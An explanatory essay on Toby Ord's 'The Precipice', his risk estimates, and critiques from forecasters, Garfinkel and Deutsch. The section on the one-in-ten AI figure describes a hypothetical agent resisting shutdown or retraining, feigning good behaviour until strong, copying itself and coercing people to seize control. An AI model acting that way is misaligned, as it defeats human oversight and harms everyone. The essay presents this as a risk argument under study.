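# Joe Walker's interview with Toby Ord on The Precipice and existential risk

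## The interview and the book behind it

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, published in March 2020, is a book by the philosopher Toby Ord about the ways humanity could lose its future. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, a disaster from which humanity never recovers, whether or not anybody survives it. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He thinks the largest single source of that risk is unaligned AI, meaning a highly capable AI system whose goals differ from what people want, and he puts the chance of a catastrophe from it at about one in ten. Joe Walker is an Australian podcast host with a long-standing interest in what people can and cannot know about the future.

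### The two speakers

On *The Joe Walker Podcast*, Walker interviews founders, scientists, scholars, economists and public intellectuals, often at length. His conversations with the physicist Stephen Wolfram, the former Australian Treasury secretary Ken Henry and the strategist Hugh White each run to more than four hours. Before interviewing White, he asked for the eleven books that had most shaped White's thinking, and the two then discussed them one at a time. The podcast was called *The Jolly Swagman Podcast* until Walker renamed it in 2023.

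Several of Walker's guests distrust numbers like Ord's. In August 2020 he spoke with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, about radical uncertainty, the idea that some futures are too open for anyone to list the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. He interviewed King's co-author John Kay in May 2021. In April 2022 the physicist David Deutsch argued on the show against Bayesianism, the view that it is always rational to express beliefs as probabilities. In November 2020 Walker and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed, among other things, why anyone should care about the distant future.

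Walker's interview with Ord is hard to find. The podcast's feed has no episode with Ord between February 2020 and November 2023, when an interview about a new book would be most likely, and none between late May and December 2025. No transcript appears in web searches. The interview's title, date, length, running order and content are therefore unknown, so Ord's views have to come from the book and other interviews. The remaining places to look are the episodes from before February 2020, those from November 2023 to May 2025, and Walker's website, where he posts transcripts.

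Ord was born in Australia and has spent most of his career at Oxford. His early work was on global health and poverty. In 2009 he and another Oxford philosopher, Will MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the same circle, members have pledged more than $3 billion. Effective altruism grew partly out of the society. It is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time. In the book Ord admits that he was slow to turn to the far future because there was so much suffering in the present.

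Ord wrote *The Precipice* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005 and closed in 2024. He now works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The book took him several years. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, a public conversation at the effective altruism conference EA Global, he told MacAskill that he had already been working on it for a couple of years. They also discussed the odds of a catastrophe this century.

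*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), published the week the book came out, is the best substitute source for the shape of a long conversation about it. The estimates come up within ten minutes. Ord then goes through asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and threats from space, and adds these up into a total for natural risk. He turns to anthropogenic (human-caused) risk only after three quarters of an hour. He spends about twenty minutes on climate change, then moves to what he calls risk factors, such as a war between great powers, which might not end humanity's prospects directly but would make other catastrophes more likely. The order follows the book's, because natural risks have a long record that Ord can measure the newer ones against.

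### Power without wisdom

Ord's thesis is that humanity acquired the power to destroy itself in the twentieth century but has not yet acquired the wisdom to handle that power. He put it this way in a 2019 talk in London, a few months before the book was published. He explained that the stakes are so high because, if all goes well, human history has barely begun and the species could last for billions of years. Ord credits the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that we had become powerful without becoming equally wise.

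Ord calls the period in which this mismatch lasts "the Precipice". In *How can we save the world?*, a July 2021 Clearer Thinking podcast episode with Spencer Greenberg, he says we are living in it now. He dates its start to 16 July 1945, when American scientists set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert.

The story of that test shows what he means by a lack of wisdom. Three years earlier, physicists on the bomb project had worried that the heat of the explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that this could not happen, and they were right. But a small group settled the question in secret, with everybody else's lives at stake. The physics of the period was also fallible. In 1954 American designers tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, believing that one form of lithium in it would play no real part in the reaction.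 The lithium did play a part, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had expected. Ord objects to the procedure, since nobody had set a standard for how sure one must be before taking such a risk. He does not infer that the atmosphere had a serious chance of catching fire in 1945.

The claim that humanity gained the power to destroy itself in the twentieth century is somewhat loose if it means that the necessary weapons already existed. The bombs of 1945 could destroy cities, but not humanity, and Ord doubts that even a full nuclear war today would kill everyone. Places such as New Zealand would probably survive the years of cold and failed harvests that might follow. The claim holds up better as a description of where technology was heading. Nuclear weapons were the first technology to bring humanity's destruction into serious discussion, and Ord expects engineered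 diseases and advanced AI to be worse. *Risky Business*, Lacey's account of a seminar Ord gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, describes the same progression from nuclear weapons to bioengineering, with a few people gaining more and more power to cause changes that nobody can undo.

The half of the thesis about wisdom is harder to test. Signs in its favour include how little governments spend on these dangers, and signs against it include the fall in the world's nuclear stockpile from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to fewer than 13,000. Ord's view requires only that people learn more slowly than their technology advances.

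He also thinks the period has to be short, partly because of arithmetic. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of getting through *n* centuries would be (5/6)ⁿ, which falls below one half after four centuries and to about 16 per cent after ten. Either humanity brings the risk down to a very low level and keeps it there, a condition Ord calls existential security, or the catastrophe eventually happens.

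### A book about catastrophe, in March 2020

Ord finished writing *The Precipice* before anybody had heard of COVID-19, and it went on sale as countries were starting to lock down. Within about five weeks he had given long interviews to 80,000 Hours, Vox and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The *Guardian* printed part of his section on pandemics word for word, according to *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, a University of Oxford alumni profile. The profile's writer wondered whether there could be a better time to publish such a book.

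The pandemic gave interviewers an easy way to introduce Ord's subject. The introduction to Vox's *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020) presents it as a reminder that rare, extreme events do happen, and adds that everyone knew a respiratory virus could spread from animals around the world but preferred not to think about it. That is fair, and it supports one part of Ord's case, that societies neglect dangers they have been warned about, but it isn't evidence of how likely an existential catastrophe is. COVID-19 killed millions of people but never came close to ending humanity's prospects, and a reader who came to the book because of the virus could easily confuse the two kinds of disaster.

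The book continued to receive attention after the lockdowns. 80,000 Hours reports that many policymakers read it and that *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's plan for his second term, refers to it extensively.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By potential he means the whole range of futures still open to us, including those that depend on things nobody has invented yet. He counts this potential as destroyed even if a remote chance of recovery remains, as long as nearly everything worth hoping for is gone. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe, measured as its probability over a stated period, which for Ord is the next hundred years.

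Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord defines it in terms of humanity instead, because humans are the only beings we know of who can act on moral reasons. He doesn't think that only humans matter, but he thinks that whether the future goes well for anyone, animals included, depends on humans. He counts our descendants as part of humanity even if they become quite different from us.

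The clearest case is extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across could cause it, or possibly a disease designed to spread easily and kill nearly everyone it infected.

Humanity can also lose its potential while people survive. One way is an unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation breaks down everywhere and the survivors can never rebuild it, perhaps because extreme warming or other environmental damage has left the planet too poor to farm. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but Europe recovered. Because a collapse must be global and permanent to count, Ord thinks most of the disasters people picture when they hear the word "apocalypse" would not qualify.

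The other way is for civilisation to survive in a terrible and permanent form, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. The obvious example is a world government like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with surveillance good enough to stop any revolt from succeeding. Past tyrannies ended because of foreign rivals, the tyrant's death or an uprising, and a regime that had eliminated all three threats might last as long as the species. Ord adds that nobody need intend such an outcome, since competition between states or companies could push everyone into a world that none of them wanted. Everyone might even want the dystopia, if they had locked themselves into a shared moral mistake.

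The last form is the hardest to define, because calling a lasting order terrible requires a judgement about values, which people disagree about. Extinction doesn't raise this problem. But if the definition left out the last form, a permanent worldwide slave state would not count as an existential catastrophe, because the slaves would still be alive.

Under this definition, Ord's headline figure of one in six covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. Vox mistakenly describes the figure as the chance of humanity "going completely extinct" by the end of the century. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not count towards the one in six if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

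### What a credence is

The University of Oxford's profile takes its title from Ord's own comparison of his one-in-six figure to the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette. The two probabilities are the same size but different in kind. Someone could check the roulette figure by spinning the cylinder thousands of times and counting how often the bullet comes up, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to check Ord's. His figure is a credence, meaning his degree of belief that a catastrophe will happen, given everything he knows.

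In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay "Truth and Probability" is on Walker's reading list for the King episode, worked out how to measure a person's credence from the bets she would accept. If she will pay at most £1 for a ticket worth £6 if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is about one in six. This method doesn't work for the end of the world, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings, but credence can also be measured by comparison with a familiar chance event. Ord thinks an existential catastrophe this century is about as likely as rolling a three with a fair die.

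Credences are personal, but they must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a probability of one in three and its absence a probability of five in six. To her, a ticket that pays £6 if the catastrophe happens is worth £2, and a ticket that pays £6 if it doesn't is worth £5. She will therefore pay £7 for the pair, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so she will lose £1 whatever happens. To avoid sure losses of this kind, she must have credences that obey the rules of probability. If she gives a catastrophe one in six, for example, she must give its absence five in six. She should also revise her credences when the evidence changes.

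Two people can follow these rules and still give estimates of the risk over the next hundred years that differ by a factor of a hundred, because they started from different assumptions or give different weight to the same facts. The outcome will not settle who was right either. If 2120 arrives without an existential catastrophe, that will not show that Ord was mistaken, because he thinks that result is five times as likely as a catastrophe.

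## How Ord reached one in six, and one in ten for AI

Ord built his one in six from separate estimates for each danger, which he lists in a table in the book. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he deliberately kept these numbers, which are his own judgements, apart from the rest of the text. Elsewhere he reports what scientists have measured, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about "serious" risks without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. He doesn't expect his few pages on each danger to persuade every reader of his number.

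| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
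| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord offers these figures as orders of magnitude. He also dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last day a mission to deflect it could still have worked. Warming that passed the point of no return in 2090 would therefore count towards this century's risk, even if civilisation didn't collapse until 2300.

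### Natural risks and the survival record

Ord can start from measurements for some natural dangers. Astronomers estimate a chance of about one in 1.5 million that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in an average century. They know of four that size on orbits near ours, and none will hit us in the next hundred years, so the risk this century is at most a hundredth of the average. Comets that large are about as likely to hit, and are harder to detect and deflect.

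Estimating the risk from supervolcanoes takes more guesswork. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of an eruption that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock is about one in 200 per century. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from one is 1 in 10,000, which implies that about one such eruption in fifty would end humanity's prospects. He thinks they are so survivable because our species has already lived through about ten of them, at a rate of one in 200 per century.

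A list like this can't cover dangers that nobody has discovered. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and they found gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from distant galaxies, with satellites meant to detect Soviet nuclear tests. So Ord adds an argument that covers every natural risk, known or unknown. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century were *r*, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about two in a billion if *r* is 1 per cent, about one in 800 if *r* is one in 300, 37 per cent if *r* is one in 2,000, and 82 per cent if *r* is one in 10,000.

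Our survival therefore makes a natural risk of 1 per cent almost impossible to believe, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 in 2,000 or anything lower. Ord needs other evidence for the 1 in 10,000 in his table. The genus *Homo* is much older than our species, and a typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, or 10,000 centuries. People are probably also harder to wipe out now than when they all lived in Africa, since they have spread across the continents and grow many different crops.

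Wiblin raised a well-known difficulty with this argument. Suppose thousands of planets had people on them, and disasters wiped out most of these populations every century. The survivors would see that their own planet had never had such a disaster and wrongly conclude that they were safe. Ord answered that if the risk were that high, almost everybody who ever asked the question would be living early in their species' history, so the fact that we are 2,000 centuries in is some evidence that the risk is lower. Wiblin's co-host, Arden Koehler, pointed out that a species may need most of that time to become intelligent enough to ask. Ord conceded that this complicates things, and that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence would cause trouble for parts of the book. The difficulty matters less for asteroids, because astronomers can count them without relying on our record of survival.

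### Why new technologies have no such record

The same reasoning is much weaker when the record is short. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that about fifty centuries have passed since the first cities and writing, which supports an upper limit of about 2 per cent per century on the risk to civilisation. The limit rises to 50 per cent when the record covers only the two centuries or so since the industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and nobody has yet lived through a century with cheap genetic engineering or AGI.

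For Ord, the lack of a record means only that anyone who starts out worried about a technology has no comparable evidence to reassure them. It doesn't show that the technology is dangerous, so he needs a separate argument for each large number in the table.

Ord rates engineered pandemics over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because someone who designs a weapon may want everyone dead. Evolution favours germs that spread, and these kill their hosts only so far as killing helps them spread. He attributes little of the risk to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more infectious or deadly to study it, because the results stay fairly close to the wild strains. He worries more about military programmes and about cults that want to kill everyone, although cults have far fewer resources. Nobody has done this so far, which is some comfort, but only a few people have ever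 had the skills. If a hundred times as many people acquire them, we can't infer much from past restraint.

Ord bases his one in 30 for unforeseen risks on how badly people have predicted such risks before. Someone in 1920 who tried to list the greatest dangers of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in Ord's table. He admitted to Wiblin and Koehler that he found it harder to explain why this number shouldn't be higher.

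### From the table to one in six

Multiplying the chances of escaping each risk gives the chance of escaping them all. Humanity has a 9 in 10 chance of escaping an AI catastrophe, 29 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 29 in 30 for unforeseen risks and 49 in 50 for the other anthropogenic risks. The product of those four is 0.824, and the remaining rows lower it only to 0.822. That leaves a risk of about 18 per cent, or one in 5.6, which Ord rounds to one in six.

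This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they probably aren't. A world whose governments can't cooperate would handle both AI and engineered diseases badly, so the disasters would tend to occur in the same possible futures and the total risk would be smaller. But the total can't be smaller than the largest single risk, 10 per cent, or larger than the sum of them all, 19 per cent. How the risks are connected therefore matters less than whether the AI figure is right, since the total without AI would be about 9 per cent.

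The one in six also assumes that people will act to reduce the danger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity kept mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the chance of catastrophe this century at about one in three. He expects people to act because he thinks near misses will frighten them as AI and biotechnology become more powerful, and because he thinks the case for protecting everything people value can persuade almost anyone. He wondered whether one in three should be the headline figure, since it better shows how much there is to gain from acting.

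Ord published the lower number because "business as usual" is hard to define. It might mean that spending on safety stays the same, or that it keeps growing at its present rate. But this means the one in six includes a forecast about politics. A reader who agrees with him about the technologies but expects governments to do little would put the risk closer to one in three.

### One in two, times one in five

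Ord reaches his estimate of one in ten for AI by multiplying two probabilities. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of its future, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of losing it.

His 50 per cent estimate is based partly on his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and partly on surveys, in which AI experts and the public gave roughly the same figure. The public's agreement adds little, since most people learn about AI research only from experts and journalists. But Ord's main point is that, even in 2020, an estimate of, say, 2 per cent would have needed a good reason.

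The argument for the 20 per cent starts with our power over other species. We decide what happens to blackbirds and orangutans because we can think, communicate and work together in ways that they can't. A system that was better than us at all three could take our place, and the future would then depend on what the system was trying to achieve.

In the book, Ord has in mind an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its designers give it a numerical reward for certain results, and it learns to act in whatever way brings the most reward. To make the agent safe, they would need a reward that captured everything people care about. Nobody can write that down, because human values are too complicated and we don't fully understand them. Designers could instead try to have the agent learn our values from our behaviour, but when Ord was writing, nobody knew how to do that reliably either.

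Designers normally correct their mistakes after they see what a product does, but a capable agent would have reason to stop them. If they switch it off, it can't earn any more reward. If they change its reward, its future actions will score badly by its current standard. An agent that understands its situation well enough can work out that it will get more of what it is aiming for if people can't interfere, even if it doesn't hate anyone or fear death. For the same reason, it might behave well until it was strong enough not to need their permission.

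People often doubt that software could take control of anything because they imagine it would need robots. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that Hitler and Stalin each began as one man and gained most of their power by getting other people to act for them. An AI system could copy itself onto millions of poorly protected computers and use payment, threats or temptation to get people to do its physical work. It might build something like a vast criminal organisation with the power of a state, and by then it would be almost impossible to remove. Ord doesn't claim that it would kill everyone, since it might find humans the most interesting things it had access to and keep us around for that reason. But we would no longer have any say in our future, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

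Koehler doubted that people would bring about something that none of them wanted. Ord agreed that nobody would probably switch on a machine that was certain to ruin everything. But he expects the evidence to be less clear, with some developers putting the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and others at 2 per cent. Those who think the danger is small will be the ones who go ahead, pushed on by money and military rivalry. He added that some strategists saw nuclear weapons' power to destroy both sides as a reason to build them.

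This argument explains how a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is. Ord reached one in five mainly by refusing to start near zero. Once something more intelligent than humanity exists, he thinks any chance of losing control between 5 and 95 per cent is a reasonable starting point, and he noted that the people working hardest on the problem found it extremely difficult. If somebody put the total risk from AI at 2 per cent instead of 10, he would consider that a fairly small disagreement that changes little about what to do. With the same 50 per cent chance of building such a system, 2 per cent would mean a one in 25 chance of losing control of it.

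Wiblin suggested another reason why the estimate for AI is so much higher than for the other risks. Any danger has to arise, spread across the whole world and then reach the last survivors, and most fail at the last two stages. Even a terrible disease would struggle to reach remote islands and submarine crews, but an AI system could seek them out. Ord agreed that intent makes those stages easier to imagine. He also agreed with Koehler that his estimates tend to be highest for the least familiar dangers, because there is no history to show that those disasters are rare. The AI figure is an average over a very wide range of possibilities, so it is among the numbers in the table most likely to change with new evidence.

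### What has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the largest risks in light of new evidence. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, and scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and the loss of a foundation that had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He found large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new figures and thought none of the old ones had "moved that far".

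AI itself had changed. The leading systems of 2019 learned to win games by reinforcement learning and had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting text, including an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong. This weakens one step of the book's argument, since designers no longer have to find a way to tell a machine what people value, though they still have to make it act on those values. Language models were also not agents by default, so Ord concluded that the scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them. He weighed these changes against the race between companies, which in 2023 had spread from a few laboratories to some of the largest firms in the world. He feared that these firms would release systems too early and resist regulation.

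In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked him whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," he said. He called it a gift that the easiest way to build capable AI had turned out to involve imitating humans, and noted that nobody had chosen this for safety reasons. He was still very worried about the race, and had seen evidence that companies would cut corners to win it.

He also saw some hope in the fact that companies were improving their models by letting them spend longer on each task. If the first human-level system costs $10,000 an hour to run, researchers can study it before it is cheap enough for widespread use, though he didn't expect such prices to last.

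Part of that advantage has since been lost. Companies now train language models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving mathematics and programming problems, and sell the results as agents that can work for long periods without supervision. These systems still have far more information about human values than the game-playing systems did. But they are closer to the agents in Ord's book than the chatbots of 2023, so his worry about machines with reasons to resist correction applies to them more directly.

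### What earlier AGI does to the estimate

The other part of the AI estimate, the 50 per cent chance of building such a system, now looks too low. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning systems that could take over the world if unaligned and that are doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he is 80 per cent confident that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

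Other forecasters in the essay differ widely on the date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but he accepts that the question is now debatable.

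These disagreements matter a lot for anyone planning the next ten years, but much less for Ord's estimate of risk over a century, because 2030 and 2045 both fall well within it. He now gives transformative AI about a 90 per cent chance of arriving within a hundred years. In 2020 he gave a 50 per cent chance to something more intelligent than humanity. The two definitions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the increase.

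Suppose only this number changes. A 90 per cent chance of building such a system, multiplied by the old 20 per cent chance of losing control of it, gives a risk from AI of 18 per cent instead of 10. The table's total then rises from about 18 per cent to 25, or one in four. To keep the AI risk at one in ten, the chance of losing control would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 11. Neither result is Ord's own estimate.

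The information about human values encoded in language models might justify lowering the chance of losing control, while an early arrival of AGI would leave people less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise it. Certainty that AGI will arrive could at most double Ord's one in ten, so anyone whose estimate is above 20 per cent must also think that humanity is more likely to lose control of AGI than Ord thought in 2020.

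## How much weight the estimates can bear

In April 2022, Walker's *Against Bayesianism* asked whether it makes sense to put numbers on beliefs about matters such as scientific theories or the future. One of his doubts came from *Rational Decisions*, a book by the economist Ken Binmore. Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed the modern theory of how to make decisions with credences, thought the theory made sense only in "small worlds", such as a card game, where a person can think through every possibility before acting. Walker's examples of large worlds were high finance and the economy as a whole, where people can only deal with some problems when they reach them.

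The next hundred years are a "large world", meaning that we can't list all the possible outcomes in advance. Ord's table of risk estimates includes a row for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Numbers or words

Ord gives numbers because words such as "small" or "serious" hide disagreement. In 1951, for example, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they all approved that wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

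In the book, Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range from about 3 to 30 per cent. The total risk, which he puts at one in six, would be about 6 per cent if every figure in the table were three times too high, and about 47 per cent if every figure were three times too low.

Some of his conclusions would hold despite even larger errors. He rates AI as 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets. If his estimate were ten times too high for AI and ten times too low for asteroids and comets, AI would still be 1,000 times as dangerous. But he rates AI only three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and ordinary errors could reverse that order.

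A drawback of giving numbers is that people repeat them without the warning that came with them. The "one in ten" for AI also appears in the same table as the "one in a million" for asteroids, although astronomers have counted asteroids and the AI estimate has no comparable count behind it.

### A lower estimate from the same institute

Ben Garfinkel, Ord's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a much lower estimate in 2020, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He had gone back over the arguments that first persuaded many people to worry, mainly those of Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and found them weaker than he had expected.

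Those arguments often imagined a single system that went from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. Garfinkel thought AI would probably improve more gradually, with many systems in use along the way, so people would see small versions of each problem first and have time to fix them.

He also doubted that engineers would build a brilliant machine and only afterwards work out how to give it the right goals, because in practice they have to do both together. A household robot that wrecked the furniture while cleaning would be a bad product, so its makers would keep working on it until it stopped. He didn't think much followed from the fact that *most possible* goals would lead a powerful agent to harm people. Engineers don't put aeroplane parts together at random, so it doesn't matter that most arrangements of those parts couldn't fly.

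These are good reasons to expect developers to catch the mistakes they can see. They apply less to the agent Ord fears, whose early versions would look fine because it behaves well only while it is weak. Garfinkel didn't think he had shown that AI was safe, and he still wanted more people to work on the problem.

Garfinkel's whole range lies below 3 per cent, the bottom of Ord's. The two men knew the same literature and many of the same people, so Ord's factor of three seems to understate how far well-informed people can differ.

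### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people make predictions, tested whether such disagreements shrink when people debate them. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October with 169 participants. About half were experts on the dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

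*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then mixed the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally showed each team another team's reasoning.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer, and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts of extinction, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to take the questions seriously, but it rewards them for knowing what the group thinks, and the group may be wrong.

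These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The forecasts for extinction can't be compared directly with Ord's figures, because the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people were left. A permanent machine takeover that left a few million people alive would count towards Ord's figure but not the tournament's. This difference in definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Ord's 10 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity at only about 2 per cent. To reach Ord's figure, they would have to think that AI was several times more likely to take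 over without killing on that scale than with it.

Months of debate changed the forecasts very little. At the end, the experts' median for extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither group is neutral. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, where people often start working on existential risk because they are already worried about it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, where it is usually right to predict no dramatic change, and that habit may not serve them well over eighty years.

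The organisers also found that the form of the question can change the answer enormously. When they asked members of the public who had been to college for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was a few per cent. When they asked for it as "one in how many" and listed some rare events for comparison, the median was less than one in ten million. Few people have any practice with probabilities this small, so surveys of the public are very weak evidence about the risk.

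### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but the tournament also included questions about the near future. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

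Both groups badly underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Four of the questions were about how soon AI systems would reach high scores on standard tests. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
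| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The olympiad result surprised them most. The superforecasters had expected AI to reach that standard in about 2035 and the experts in about 2030, but it did so in July 2025.

The scores do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. All four questions depend on how fast AI improves, and a forecaster who was wrong about the pace would probably get all of them wrong, so they amount to little more than one test. The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the settled questions were more or less worried about long-term risk than the others, and found no clear difference.

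The results do matter for anyone whose low estimate rests on slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.38 per cent because she thought AI had only an even chance of becoming powerful enough by 2100. If she now thinks that is certain, and changes nothing else, her estimate doubles to 0.76 per cent, which is still only a quarter of the experts' figure. To get closer, she would have to change her mind about whether people can keep control of such a system, which mathematics scores don't measure.

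### Deutsch's objection

Garfinkel and the superforecasters think Ord's number is too high, but David Deutsch thinks there is no correct number. He told Walker that the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle because it depends on knowledge that people don't have yet, and "you can't know knowledge that you don't know." Somebody in 1900 forecasting the world's energy supply could not have included nuclear power, because scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could produce energy. To predict that discovery in enough detail to use it, the forecaster would already have had to make it.

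Knowing about one discovery in advance might not have helped the forecaster of 1900 much. Deutsch imagined telling her that nuclear power was coming. She might reasonably have concluded that people would burn far less coal and oil by mid-century, and that the planet would not warm. She could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

Walker brought Deutsch back in 2023 for *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which was advertised as covering AGI and "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He introduced Deutsch and Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, as two optimists. Deutsch's optimism doesn't imply a low P(doom). In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve, if they create the right knowledge. Nobody can say beforehand whether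 they will create it in time.

This objection weakens some of Ord's estimates more than others. As Deutsch told Walker, we can predict the orbit of Mars as long as nothing intervenes, and the same goes for an asteroid. Ord's estimate for AI is the largest in his table, and it depends the most on future knowledge, because the chance of losing control of an advanced AI system depends largely on what researchers discover about how to control one.

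But some probabilities about the future can still be meaningful. The forecaster of 1900 couldn't have described a nuclear reactor, but she could have correctly thought it likely that people would find an important new source of energy within a hundred years. Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is a similar judgement. Deutsch would probably reply that she was assuming the future would resemble the past, which he thinks nobody is entitled to do.

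Deutsch also has a logical argument against using probabilities to judge theories. He told Walker that the philosophers Karl Popper and David Miller proved in the 1980s that evidence lowers the probability of the part of a theory that goes beyond that evidence. For example, the theory that two fair coins have both landed heads has a probability of one in four, which rises to one in two once we see that the first coin is heads. Popper and Miller say the theory adds to this evidence the claim "if the first coin is heads, so is the second". The probability of that claim was three in four before we looked and fell to one in two afterward. Critics answer that the theory adds only the claim "the second coin is heads", whose probability hasn't changed.

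Even if Popper and Miller are right, their proof has little to do with Ord's figure, which is the probability of an event, not of a scientific theory being true. Deutsch himself told Walker that he had no objection to the correct use of conditional probabilities and wasn't aware of having any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory. Savage's restriction of that theory to small worlds is the harder problem for Ord, because Savage built the theory.

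### Deciding without a number

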